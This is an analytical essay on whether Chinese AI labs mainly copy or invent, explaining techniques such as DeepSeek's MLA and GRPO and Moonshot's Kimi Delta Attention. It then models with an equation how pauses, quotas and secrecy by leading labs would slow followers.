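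Qwen replaced Llama among small and medium-sized models, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu now supply the largest ones. A few American suppliers remain. OpenAI, a leader, released the gpt-oss family in 2025, and Google releases its Gemma models, though both keep their best models closed. Lambert and Brand found that the larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super drew 17 to 20 times the downloads they expected for models of that size. Nvidia has a lasting reason to continue because, in Hugging Face's view, chipmakers' models also advertise their hardware.

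Chinese labs could also stop releasing their models. The House chairmen say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, though Sequoia says no policy is final. Sequoia expects that if the releases ended, Western companies' products would keep working but fall behind. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately.

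Moonshot has a strong motive to keep releasing, however. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing Kimi K3 because it had too few chips to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues there that publishing the weights lets a lab use other companies' computers, since those companies can run the model for customers. This motive would weaken if Chinese labs got more chips.

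A Western follower that lost access to Chinese models could also pre-train its own. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in February 2025, did so 17 months later in its first major training effort. The resulting model, Inkling, was about level with a Chinese model from January 2026, which put the company roughly half a year behind the best open models. A company without such experienced founders would probably need longer.

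## What do followers invent for themselves?

Followers invent a good deal, and other labs, mostly fellow followers, use much of it. Nearly all of these inventions make a known ability cheaper, and no follower short of compute has clearly been first to a new ability. The inventions are still the best evidence against the claim that followers advance mainly by copying, because leading labs no longer publish their designs and a model's answers don't reveal how it works inside. Two techniques from DeepSeek and two from Moonshot illustrate this work.

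### DeepSeek's compressed memory

A language model writes each token using attention, which compares the current token with every earlier one and draws information from the relevant ones. For each earlier token, the model stores a key, the list of numbers used in the comparison, and a value, the information that token contributes. Every layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The stored keys and values take up a lot of chip memory in a long conversation.

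DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it published with its V2 model in May 2024, reduces how much a model stores for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers of 128 heads, and each key or value has 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers for all the heads, plus 64 that help track the token's position. The model multiplies the compressed list by matrices to recover each head's keys and values. Training sets those matrices along with the rest of the model, so the compression keeps whatever helps prediction most.

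The table gives the memory for one conversation of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number.

| Design | Numbers per token in each layer | Memory for the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 32,768 | 400 GB |
| Grouped attention, 8 shared sets of keys and values | 2,048 | 25 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 7 GB |

The Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used have 80 GB of memory each, so ordinary attention would need five of them just to store this conversation's keys and values. But most labs had already moved to grouped attention, in which heads share keys and values, so MLA's realistic saving is three- to fourfold. DeepSeek also reported that models with MLA predicted text slightly better than models with ordinary attention, while models with grouped attention did slightly worse.

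DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that MLA began with a young researcher who had studied how attention designs evolved, and that a team then needed months to make it work. Some of those earlier designs came from Google, where Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019 that attention heads share keys and values.

### Reinforcement learning without a second network

In RL, the training program has to know whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. OpenAI's method from 2017, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the score, and that network is often as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from February 2024, drops it. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the program compares each attempt's score *r* with the group's:

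advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, and limits how far each update can move the model. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

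For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, dropping the second network saves a great deal of memory and compute. DeepSeek's first test raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, which shows that the method worked but not that it was better than OpenAI's. DeepSeek-R1 is stronger evidence, and so is Mistral's decision to use a modified GRPO for its 2025 Magistral reasoning models, which it deliberately trained without other models' reasoning traces.

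### Moonshot's fixed-size memory

MLA shrinks the stored keys and values, but the store still grows with every token, and an agent's long task can reach a million tokens. Linear attention replaces the growing store with a table of fixed size. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces how researchers improved linear attention in steps, ending with Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA).

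Suppose a program sets a variable to 3 and later to 7. Plain linear attention adds each new entry to the table, so a lookup returns 10. The delta rule subtracts what the table currently returns for that key before it writes the new value, so the lookup returns 7. A forget gate then lets old entries fade. At a rate of 0.9 per token, 12 percent of an entry is left after 20 tokens. Gated DeltaNet, the design that KDA extends, uses one rate for a whole head. KDA learns a separate rate for each channel (each number in the key), as the earlier Gated Linear Attention did, so one channel can fade at 0.9 while another, at 0.999, still keeps 98 percent. The full update is

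S_t = (I − β k kᵀ) · Diag(α) · S_(t−1) + β k vᵀ,

where S is the table, k and v are the new token's key and value, α holds the forgetting rates and β sets how strongly the new entry overwrites the old.

A fixed-size table cannot hold an exact record of a long text, so *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses KDA in three of every four attention layers and MLA in the fourth. Only the MLA layers, a quarter of the total, need a store that grows with the text, which explains the paper's figure of up to 75 percent less memory. The model also generated text up to six times as fast when its input was a million tokens long.

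Moonshot trained two models of the same size on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, one with MLA alone and one with the mixture.

| Test | MLA alone | KDA and MLA |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| RULER (finding facts in long texts) | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| LongBench V2 (questions about long texts) | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |

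The mixture won most of the comparisons, but its performance depended on the ratio of KDA to MLA layers. *Kimi Linear* reports that a small test model with 15 KDA layers for each MLA layer predicted unfamiliar text worse than one with MLA alone.

Gated DeltaNet came from researchers at MIT and Nvidia, one of whom, Songlin Yang, is also a co-author of *Kimi Linear*. In this case, the outside ideas came from academic research and a chipmaker, and would keep coming if the leading labs paused.

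### Letting layers choose what to read

Each layer of a standard model adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads the total. As the total grows, each layer's contribution becomes a smaller share of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, had each layer choose how much to take from every earlier output:

input to layer *l* = Σ α_i v_i, with α_i proportional to e^(w_l · v_i).

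Here v_i is the output of an earlier layer, which the program scales to a standard size before computing its weight α_i. Each layer *l* has its own learned list w_l, and the weights α_i add up to 1. Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so Moonshot's practical version groups layers into blocks and keeps one sum per block.

Chen and colleagues found that a model with the block version predicted text as well as a standard model trained with 1.25 times the compute. If compute quadruples every year, that equals about two months of growth. On a 48-billion-weight model, the MATH score rose from 53.5 to 57.1. The GPQA score rose by 7.5 points, but the usual version of that test has only 198 questions, so the gain is about 15 more correct answers.

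Outside researchers have tested the technique too. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, measured a saving of 1.35 times, slightly more than Moonshot did, and 1.30 times for mHC, a rival DeepSeek technique. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the social media company Xiaohongshu and elsewhere, had no reason to inflate Moonshot's figure because they were presenting their own extension, which saved 1.58 times. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) tested models with 220 million to 7.6 billion weights and also found a variant that beat both the standard design and Moonshot's.

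### How Moonshot built Kimi K3

Kimi K3 combines these techniques. It has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion for each token, because it divides part of each layer into 896 "experts" and activates 16 of them. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 attention layers use KDA and the other 24 use a form of MLA. Its expert layers follow essentially the same design as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Attention Residuals add about 4 percent to the cost of training.

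Some of the gains came from adapting the mathematics to the chips. KDA's fast formula divides by the accumulated forgetting, which can produce numbers too large for the 16-bit format that chips handle fastest. K3 limits forgetting to a factor of e^−5 per token. Over 16 tokens, the largest number is then e^80, about 6 × 10^34, which is below the format's limit of about 3 × 10^38. According to Oratis's study notes on the K3 report, this small change improved hardware use by an order of magnitude.

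Moonshot pre-trained K3 in four stages, raising the length of the texts from 8,000 tokens to a million. After fine-tuning, it used RL to train nine specialized versions, covering three kinds of work (general, agent tasks and coding) at three levels of effort. It then combined them into one model by on-policy distillation, so the last teachers were Moonshot's own models, whatever it had taken from Claude earlier. According to Moonshot's launch announcement, an early K3 did most of the team's work optimizing the low-level programs that run on its chips late in development.

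Moonshot's technical report puts overall efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Only Moonshot has the data behind that figure. If the gains multiply, Attention Residuals account for a factor of 1.25, and everything else, including Nvidia's design and better training data, accounts for a factor of 2. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language modeling performance had been falling about threefold a year, so Moonshot's efficiency improved at roughly the field's usual pace. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would have to improve faster than the leaders to catch up through efficiency.

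### Who adopts followers' techniques

| Technique | Origin | Also used by |
|---|---|---|
| MLA | DeepSeek | Moonshot, Zhipu |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek | Zhipu, Moonshot |
| mHC | DeepSeek | Zhipu |
| GRPO | DeepSeek | Mistral |
| KDA | Moonshot | Zhipu |
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot | the developers of AliceAI-Foundation-80B |

Raschka's notes and Chan's testimony are the sources for the adoptions by Zhipu and Moonshot. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the last model in the table uses the block version of Moonshot's technique. Academics also study the techniques, as in *Complex KDA* (2026), by a group of European researchers.

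Moonshot adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention within months of releasing K3. K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps K3's KDA layers, but in the other 24 layers a learned index selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token to attend to, or 0.2 percent of a million-token text.

A competitor's adoption of a technique is better evidence that it works than the inventor's own benchmarks, because the competitor pays for the training run. Labs also reject ideas. In Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert says some labs told him that DeepSeek's V4 seemed more complicated than necessary and that particular innovations had not improved their own models.

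Whether leaders use followers' techniques is much harder to establish, because leaders don't describe their best models. Amodei praised DeepSeek's handling of stored keys and values in a January 2025 essay but did not say Anthropic had adopted it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose design is public, use the older grouped attention instead of MLA. That is weak evidence about OpenAI's closed models, since a company might leave its best methods out of a model it releases openly.

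### What followers spend on experiments

A lab that mainly copied others would already know what works, so it could put most of its compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) tested this for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using the research spending that MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' published details, then compared the runs' share of each company's R&D compute spending with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

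| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Zhipu | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Zhipu's spending pattern resembles OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with only copying. MiniMax's estimated share of spending on final training runs is higher, as would be expected of a lab that copies, and Anthropic accused MiniMax of the largest distillation campaign it reported in February. But about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending went on one video model, and without its video models the share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

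The other spending also includes work that isn't original research, such as failed runs, models the company never released and computer-generated training data. Reproducing a rival's method takes experiments too, as DeepSeek found when it tried step-by-step scoring and tree search before R1. So the figures show that followers do a lot of work of their own, but not how much of it leads to new ideas.

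A follower can also afford to try far fewer ideas than a leader. At $5 million a test, as in the earlier worked example, MiniMax's other spending would pay for about 22 tests and OpenAI's for about 900.

### New abilities and cheaper ones

All four techniques reduce the memory or compute a model needs to do things that models could already do. A new ability is a task that no model could do before, however much memory or compute it used. The largest advances towards new abilities came from labs with a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, all from OpenAI or Google. It argues that only such labs can test whether an idea still works at scale, and that some ideas, including the Transformer, help more as training runs get larger.

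That list is short and a little unfair to the Chinese start-ups. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, and of the three, only reasoning models have appeared since then. Epoch also sees an advantage in having little compute, since a failed gamble on a small run wastes less and a lab short of compute has more reason to gamble. K3 may be an example of such a gamble. It does without explicit position information in every layer, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model that does so.

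When chips are the limit, saving compute can also make models more capable. A lab that halves the compute needed for training can use the same chips to train a model that would otherwise have needed twice as much. Processing long inputs with less compute lets an agent keep working on a task that would otherwise fill its memory. But a richer lab has usually already shown the abilities gained this way.

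Among recent follower models, K3 has the best claim to having done something first. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that K3 topped Arena's web development ratings within hours of its release, the first time an open model had beaten every closed one on a blind coding comparison. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) reports that it also led all models on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, with 53 percent. K3 did lead on these tests, but the leaders' models could already do the same tasks. Its 48-point margin over Claude Fable 5 on Arena means users would prefer its web pages about 57 percent of the time.

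An older candidate is Moonshot's first chatbot, from October 2023, which accepted 200,000 Chinese characters at once, about 2.5 times Claude's limit according to Moonshot. Reading longer texts is closer to a new ability than getting a higher score, but Google announced a model with a million-token input four months later.

Anthropic, an American lab, is the clearest case of a follower that later did something first. Its models trailed GPT-4 in 2023, but in October 2024 it became the first major lab to offer customers a model that operates a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. By then it had raised billions of dollars and its best model was at the frontier, so it was no longer a follower or short of compute.

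### What people at the Chinese labs say

Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes them as set up to be "perfect fast-followers", with many students among the main contributors and less fighting over whose idea gets into the model. University leaders told him they wanted more ambitious research, but some technical leaders doubted this would come soon because the education system and its incentives would have to change first. Lambert told Shao that the labs work from a proof of concept. He said he expects OpenAI to change how people think about AI several more times, but expects this less of Chinese companies.

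The labs were courting a Western audience, and Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, warns that the people they met were trying to make a good impression. This gave them reason to exaggerate their originality, so their doubts about it are more credible. Even an anonymous source who boasted to The Beijing News of being ahead of the visitors in technical practice made an exception for OpenAI and Anthropic.

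Liang had made the same criticism in 2024, when he said that China's real gap with the United States was between imitation and originality. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Lambert heard a similar concern in 2026, when every lab wanted more Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu has said the gap with the United States may be widening.

Interconnected (2026) reports that most of the labs' young researchers trained in China, as the Hoover study found at DeepSeek. It also reports that the labs prefer them because the field is too new for long experience to matter much. An employee of one of the labs, commenting on Lambert's article, agreed that China's engineering culture helps with execution but doubted that it would be enough to build superintelligence.

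These accounts offer two explanations for the shortage of new abilities: a lack of chips and a culture that rewards finishing known tasks. If chips are the cause, a follower that got enough of them should start to produce new abilities as well as cheaper versions of existing ones. If culture is the cause, more chips would mostly make the lab a faster follower. As long as nearly every Chinese lab is short of chips, the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

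## If the leaders slowed down, how much would the followers slow?

If the leading labs stopped improving their models, followers like the main Chinese labs would probably catch up within 9 to 12 months, then keep improving at a fifth to a half of their previous speed. DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown that they can invent things, but nobody has measured how fast they would progress using only their own work, so these estimates come from a simple equation and rough guesses about its inputs.

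### Own research plus copying

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes a follower's speed as the sum of two terms:

speed = a + δG.

Here *G* is the gap in ability between leader and follower, and *a* is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research. The constant δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, by whatever channel. The follower gains less from copying as the gap shrinks, and once the gap is gone it progresses only through its own research.

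We can measure ability in months of the leader's usual progress, so that the leader's speed is 1. A follower that stays six months behind must also have speed 1. If it gets 80 percent of its progress from copying, *a* is 0.2 and copying supplies the other 0.8. Since the gap is six months, δ is 0.8/6, or about 13 percent a month.

Now suppose the leader halts. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed, which gives

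G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ,

where G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt. Setting G(t) to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio *u* compares copied progress with own progress at the halt. If *s* is the copied share, then 1 + u = 1/(1 − s) and δ = s/lag, so

T = lag × ln(1/(1 − s)) / s.

The table uses a lag of six months, Mowshowitz's median for Kimi K3 and close to the seven-month average Epoch AI found for Chinese models. The last two columns show progress in months at the follower's old speed, so a normal year would be 12.

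| Copied share | Catch-up time (months) | Speed after catching up | Progress in year 1 | Progress in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 50% | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 12.1 | 20% | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 15.4 | 10% | 5.6 | 1.3 |

A follower that is six months behind and copies nothing would take six months to reach the leaders' current level, because it would continue at its usual speed. A follower that gets most of its progress by copying would take much longer, because it has less left to copy as it gets close and depends mainly on its own research for the rest.

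A halt also takes a long time to have its full effect. Even a follower that gets 80 percent of its progress by copying still makes half its usual progress in the first year, because it has the leader's last six months of work to absorb. It slows to a fifth of its usual speed only once it has caught up.

Gan's full version of the equation describes a future period that begins when AI can do all of a lab's programming. Compute grows throughout, and better models speed up research. In this version, a leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower passes it. The leader may still regain the lead, because a follower in front has nobody left to copy. In one of Gan's simulations, a leader pauses for 36 months while its rival secretly continues and overtakes it. The leader then restarts with the compute it built up during the pause and still reaches the end of the period first, in month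 39.6.

### A leader at half speed

A brake may slow the leader without stopping it. If the leader moves at speed *v*, the gap changes by v − a − δG each month. It settles where that change is zero, at

G* = (v − a)/δ.

At this gap the follower's speed, *a* + δG*, equals the leader's speed, *v*, so the follower ends up as slow as the leader. This requires *v* to be greater than *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. If *v* is less than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

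If a leader drops to half speed and a follower gets 80 percent of its progress by copying, the gap between them shrinks from 6 months of progress towards 2.25. The follower makes 9.0 months of progress in the first year, 6.6 in the second, and then about 6 a year, like the leader. A follower that copied only a quarter of its progress would pass the same leader after about 17 months.

So the argument for slowing only the leaders can hold even when the follower does some research of its own, provided the leaders still advance faster than the follower could through that research alone. But slowing down shrinks their lead. If a leader stopped altogether once the gap had fallen to 2.25, the follower would catch up in 6.9 months, compared with 12.1 if the leader had stopped at the outset.

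### How much do followers really copy?

Gan's central estimate is that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. This rests on two judgments in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The post includes no calculation for the one-year estimate.

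Gan uses two judgments, the follower's lag and its catch-up time, to calculate the share of its progress that the follower copies. Gan describes the result as implied by the model, not directly measured. The result cannot confirm that catching up would take a year, because that is one of the inputs, and it is very sensitive to those inputs. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a lag of 4 months implies that the follower copies 94 percent of its progress, a lag of 6 months implies 80 percent, and a lag of 8 months implies 58 percent.

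A rough check based on compute avoids the guess about catch-up time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root. To stay six months behind on its own research, a follower would then need the compute the leader had six months ago, which is half of what the leader has now. Chinese labs have roughly a tenth of the leader's compute. The square root of 0.1 is 0.32 and that of 0.5 is 0.71, so their own research would supply about 45 percent of the speed they need, and the other 55 percent must come from elsewhere. With a copied share of 55 percent, the catch-up time is 8.7 months.

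If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, their own research would supply only 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent, and Gan's figure would be about right. Gan instead combines a copied share of 81 percent with the square-root rule, which fits less well. Together they imply that the follower's research produces only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would, and Chinese labs have several times that much compute.

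This check treats everything that compute cannot explain as copying from the leaders. Some of it comes from universities, chipmakers and other followers, and would continue if the leaders stopped, so the true dependence on leaders may be lower. It may be higher for a single small lab. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Epoch thinks labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference, although it doesn't rule this out if there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. It considered whether they could do so by inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods gives a follower a chance to overtake, and Epoch expects richer labs to be at least as good at it. Epoch also cites research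 on other industries, in which a 10 percent rise in similar firms' R&D was associated with a 2 to 3 percent rise in a company's market value. This benefit is modest, and market value is a poor measure of how fast a company progresses.

Epoch was assessing a race in which the leaders use all their compute. A leader that moves its chips from research to serving customers gives up the advantage Epoch thinks matters most.

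### What the equation leaves out

Gan's equation treats the follower's own research as fixed in advance, but a lab that can no longer copy might put more people and chips into original work. If the follower that got 80 percent of its progress from copying doubled its own research when the leader halted, it would catch up in 8.2 months instead of 12.1, then continue at 40 percent of its old speed instead of 20.

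Governments might push in the same direction. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, one reader called for penalties on spreading new AI methods, but conceded that if Washington kept such knowledge from foreign powers, they would invest more in their own research. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, suggests that allowing some distillation could even help keep a competitor behind. If Xu is right, copying holds back a follower's own research, and cutting off the copying would raise *a*.

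A slowdown by the leaders would also hold followers back less over time as the followers' compute grew. Gan assumes that research capacity doubles every year. At that rate, a follower slowed to a fifth of its old speed would be back at full speed in about 2.3 years, if it could keep buying enough chips. Gan shows the same effect in a pause that both sides observe. The gap in ability does not change during the pause, but a follower needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks the pause on the first day, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two.

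AI that does research could help either side. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between when AI takes over programming and when it surpasses top human experts, so a follower catching up with a leader that had stopped would speed up on the way. But while the leaders keep advancing, Epoch expects them to benefit more, because they can run more copies of better models on their own research. In April 2026 it thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but would matter much more within a few years.

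The equation also doesn't account for a follower that chooses to slow down. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might do so because it too wants AI development to be safe. Euronews doubts this in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026), noting that China has nearly closed the gap and now leads in AI research citations, patents and robot deployment. In July Beijing launched an international AI body of its own. American followers such as Meta and xAI would have to slow down, because an American law would bind them along with the leaders.

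### Stopping research, holding back models and keeping secrets

The simplest way to slow down that the AI Futures Project proposes is a temporary pause, in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. This stops new training, but companies could still stockpile training data beforehand and make existing models cheaper to run. Followers could keep buying answers from the leaders' best models until they had little left to learn from them. The group thinks the United States would gain a year or so by acting alone, and that it could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

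Its second proposal sets quotas. A company might have to spend 70 percent of its compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, most of which it would have to publish. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable, a tenth of the share that Gan assumes leaders spend now. A Chinese lab that had a tenth of the leader's compute and spent half of it on research would then match the leader's research compute. In the equation, *v* would equal *a*, and the lead would slowly disappear. The AI Futures Project expects useful findings from the safety work to be worth another 5 percent, which would keep the leader somewhat ahead. But companies would have to publish most of that work, so followers would benefit from it too.

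If Gan's 81 percent is right, the leader could cut its research much further, to about 0.9 percent of its compute, and never lose the lead. At 0.5 percent, the follower would pass it after about 20 months.

Another proposal would let companies use AI for AI research only if the AI finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get new models before the companies could use them for their own research. A Chinese lab not bound by the rule could immediately use the newest American model for research, or distil it, while the company that made it had to wait.

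Gan simulated versions of these rules to see how long the leader could stop before the follower caught up. With no rule, the leader always had at least 9.9 months. That minimum fell to 4.5 months under a 5 percent research quota, 3.9 months under the rule on older models, and 1.5 months under a cap on monthly risk. The last two rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable and the follower is gaining on it.

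A company could also keep its research going and hold back the results. Followers can copy only what they can reach. If the leader holds every new model for *h* months and nothing leaks, the copying term becomes δ(G − h), and the gap settles at

G* = (1 − a)/δ + h.

For the follower that copies 80 percent, the first part of the lag is six months, so a three-month hold makes the lag nine months. The follower slows while the lag grows, then returns to full speed. If the leader never releases another model, the follower slows as much as it would after a halt, but the frontier keeps advancing inside the leading labs, as *America First* pointed out. Staff who leave and researchers who talk to outsiders would weaken either a temporary or a permanent hold.

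If tighter secrecy, such as better security and stricter customer checks, halved δ, the same follower would drop at once to 60 percent of its old speed. The gap would then widen, leaving more to copy through the remaining channels, so the follower would recover to 82 percent after a year and 92 percent after two. It would eventually match the leader's speed again, but 12 months behind instead of 6. Only closing every channel would slow it permanently. The recovery depends on copying speeding up in proportion to the gap, an assumption nobody has tested for AI labs.

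| Brake, for a follower that copies 80% | Leader's speed | Follower's eventual speed | What happens to the six-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in research | 0 | 20% | closes after 12 months, then the follower leads |
| Research at half speed | 50% | 50% | shrinks to 2.25 months of progress |
| Three-month hold on each model | 100% | 100% | grows to 9 months |
| Permanent hold, no leaks | 100% | 20% | keeps growing |
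| Secrecy that halves copying | 100% | 100% | grows to 12 months |

Secrecy alone delays the follower but doesn't slow it permanently. Its main value is that the leader can later halt for longer before the follower catches up. If the leader first lets the gap widen to 12 months and then halts, the follower needs 24 months to catch up. In Gan's fuller model, halving the rate of copying when the leader halts adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which Gan uses to represent chip restrictions, adds 1.5 months.

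The AI Futures Project argues that because American labs can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers, racing ahead might give China the most advanced models soon after the labs finish them. It thinks that slowing research while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead.

How much secrecy delays followers also depends on which routes to an ability stay open. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a constant chance of success per year and adds these rates together. If a follower would need an average of two years to develop an ability independently, one year by distillation or four by theft, the yearly rates are 0.5, 1 and 0.25. They add up to 1.75, so the average wait is 1/1.75 years, or about 7 months. Blocking only theft lengthens the wait to 8 months, and blocking only distillation lengthens it to 16. A group with fewer routes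 already waits longer, so withholding a model can delay ordinary companies trying to defend themselves more than it delays a well-funded rival.

CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's models. A leader that cuts off all but one of its imitators may therefore not slow any of them much.

### The access limits of 2026

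The leaders and the American government held back several models in 2026, which gives a first look at how followers respond. Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. In June it released Fable 5 to the public but kept the related Mythos 5 for a small group of companies in a program that helps makers of critical infrastructure fix software flaws (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026).

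Days later, a Commerce Department order took both new models offline until 1 July. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department never explained the order, according to Zafar (2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

Epoch and Xu had made different predictions about limits like these. Epoch wrote in April that leaders could make it hard for labs with little compute to keep up through distillation by keeping their best models for themselves or chosen customers. Xu wrote after the June order that independent labs such as Moonshot would suffer most, but only until Chinese suppliers of training data filled the gap.

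The June order lasted only 19 days, which was too short to test either view, and Moonshot must have begun pre-training Kimi K3 long before it. The hold on Mythos lasted longer, about three and a half months from Anthropic's first known internal use in February to the public release of Fable 5. K3's general ability still matched the earlier trend for Chinese models exactly, so there is no sign that the hold had slowed Moonshot by July.

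K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks, the ability Anthropic had guarded most closely. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that K3 came out ten weeks after Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. The joint British and American test then suggested a lag of about six months, the low end of Amodei's range. K3's weakness at cyberattacks fits Epoch's prediction, but the cause could instead be that Moonshot left cyber tasks out of its training.

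The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put Kimi K2.6 under two months behind if Mythos is left out, and about six months behind if the lag is counted from when Anthropic already had Mythos internally. The larger gap doesn't show that the follower has slowed, because the hold on Mythos lengthens the measured lag even if the follower's speed never changes.

By December the best Chinese model was far down Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch's prediction could also explain this, but so could the leaders' faster progress and the index's harder tests. The model came from Moonshot, one of the independent labs that Xu expected to suffer most. Either the limits had not hurt Moonshot much or it had already found a substitute. Fable 5 had been back on sale since July.
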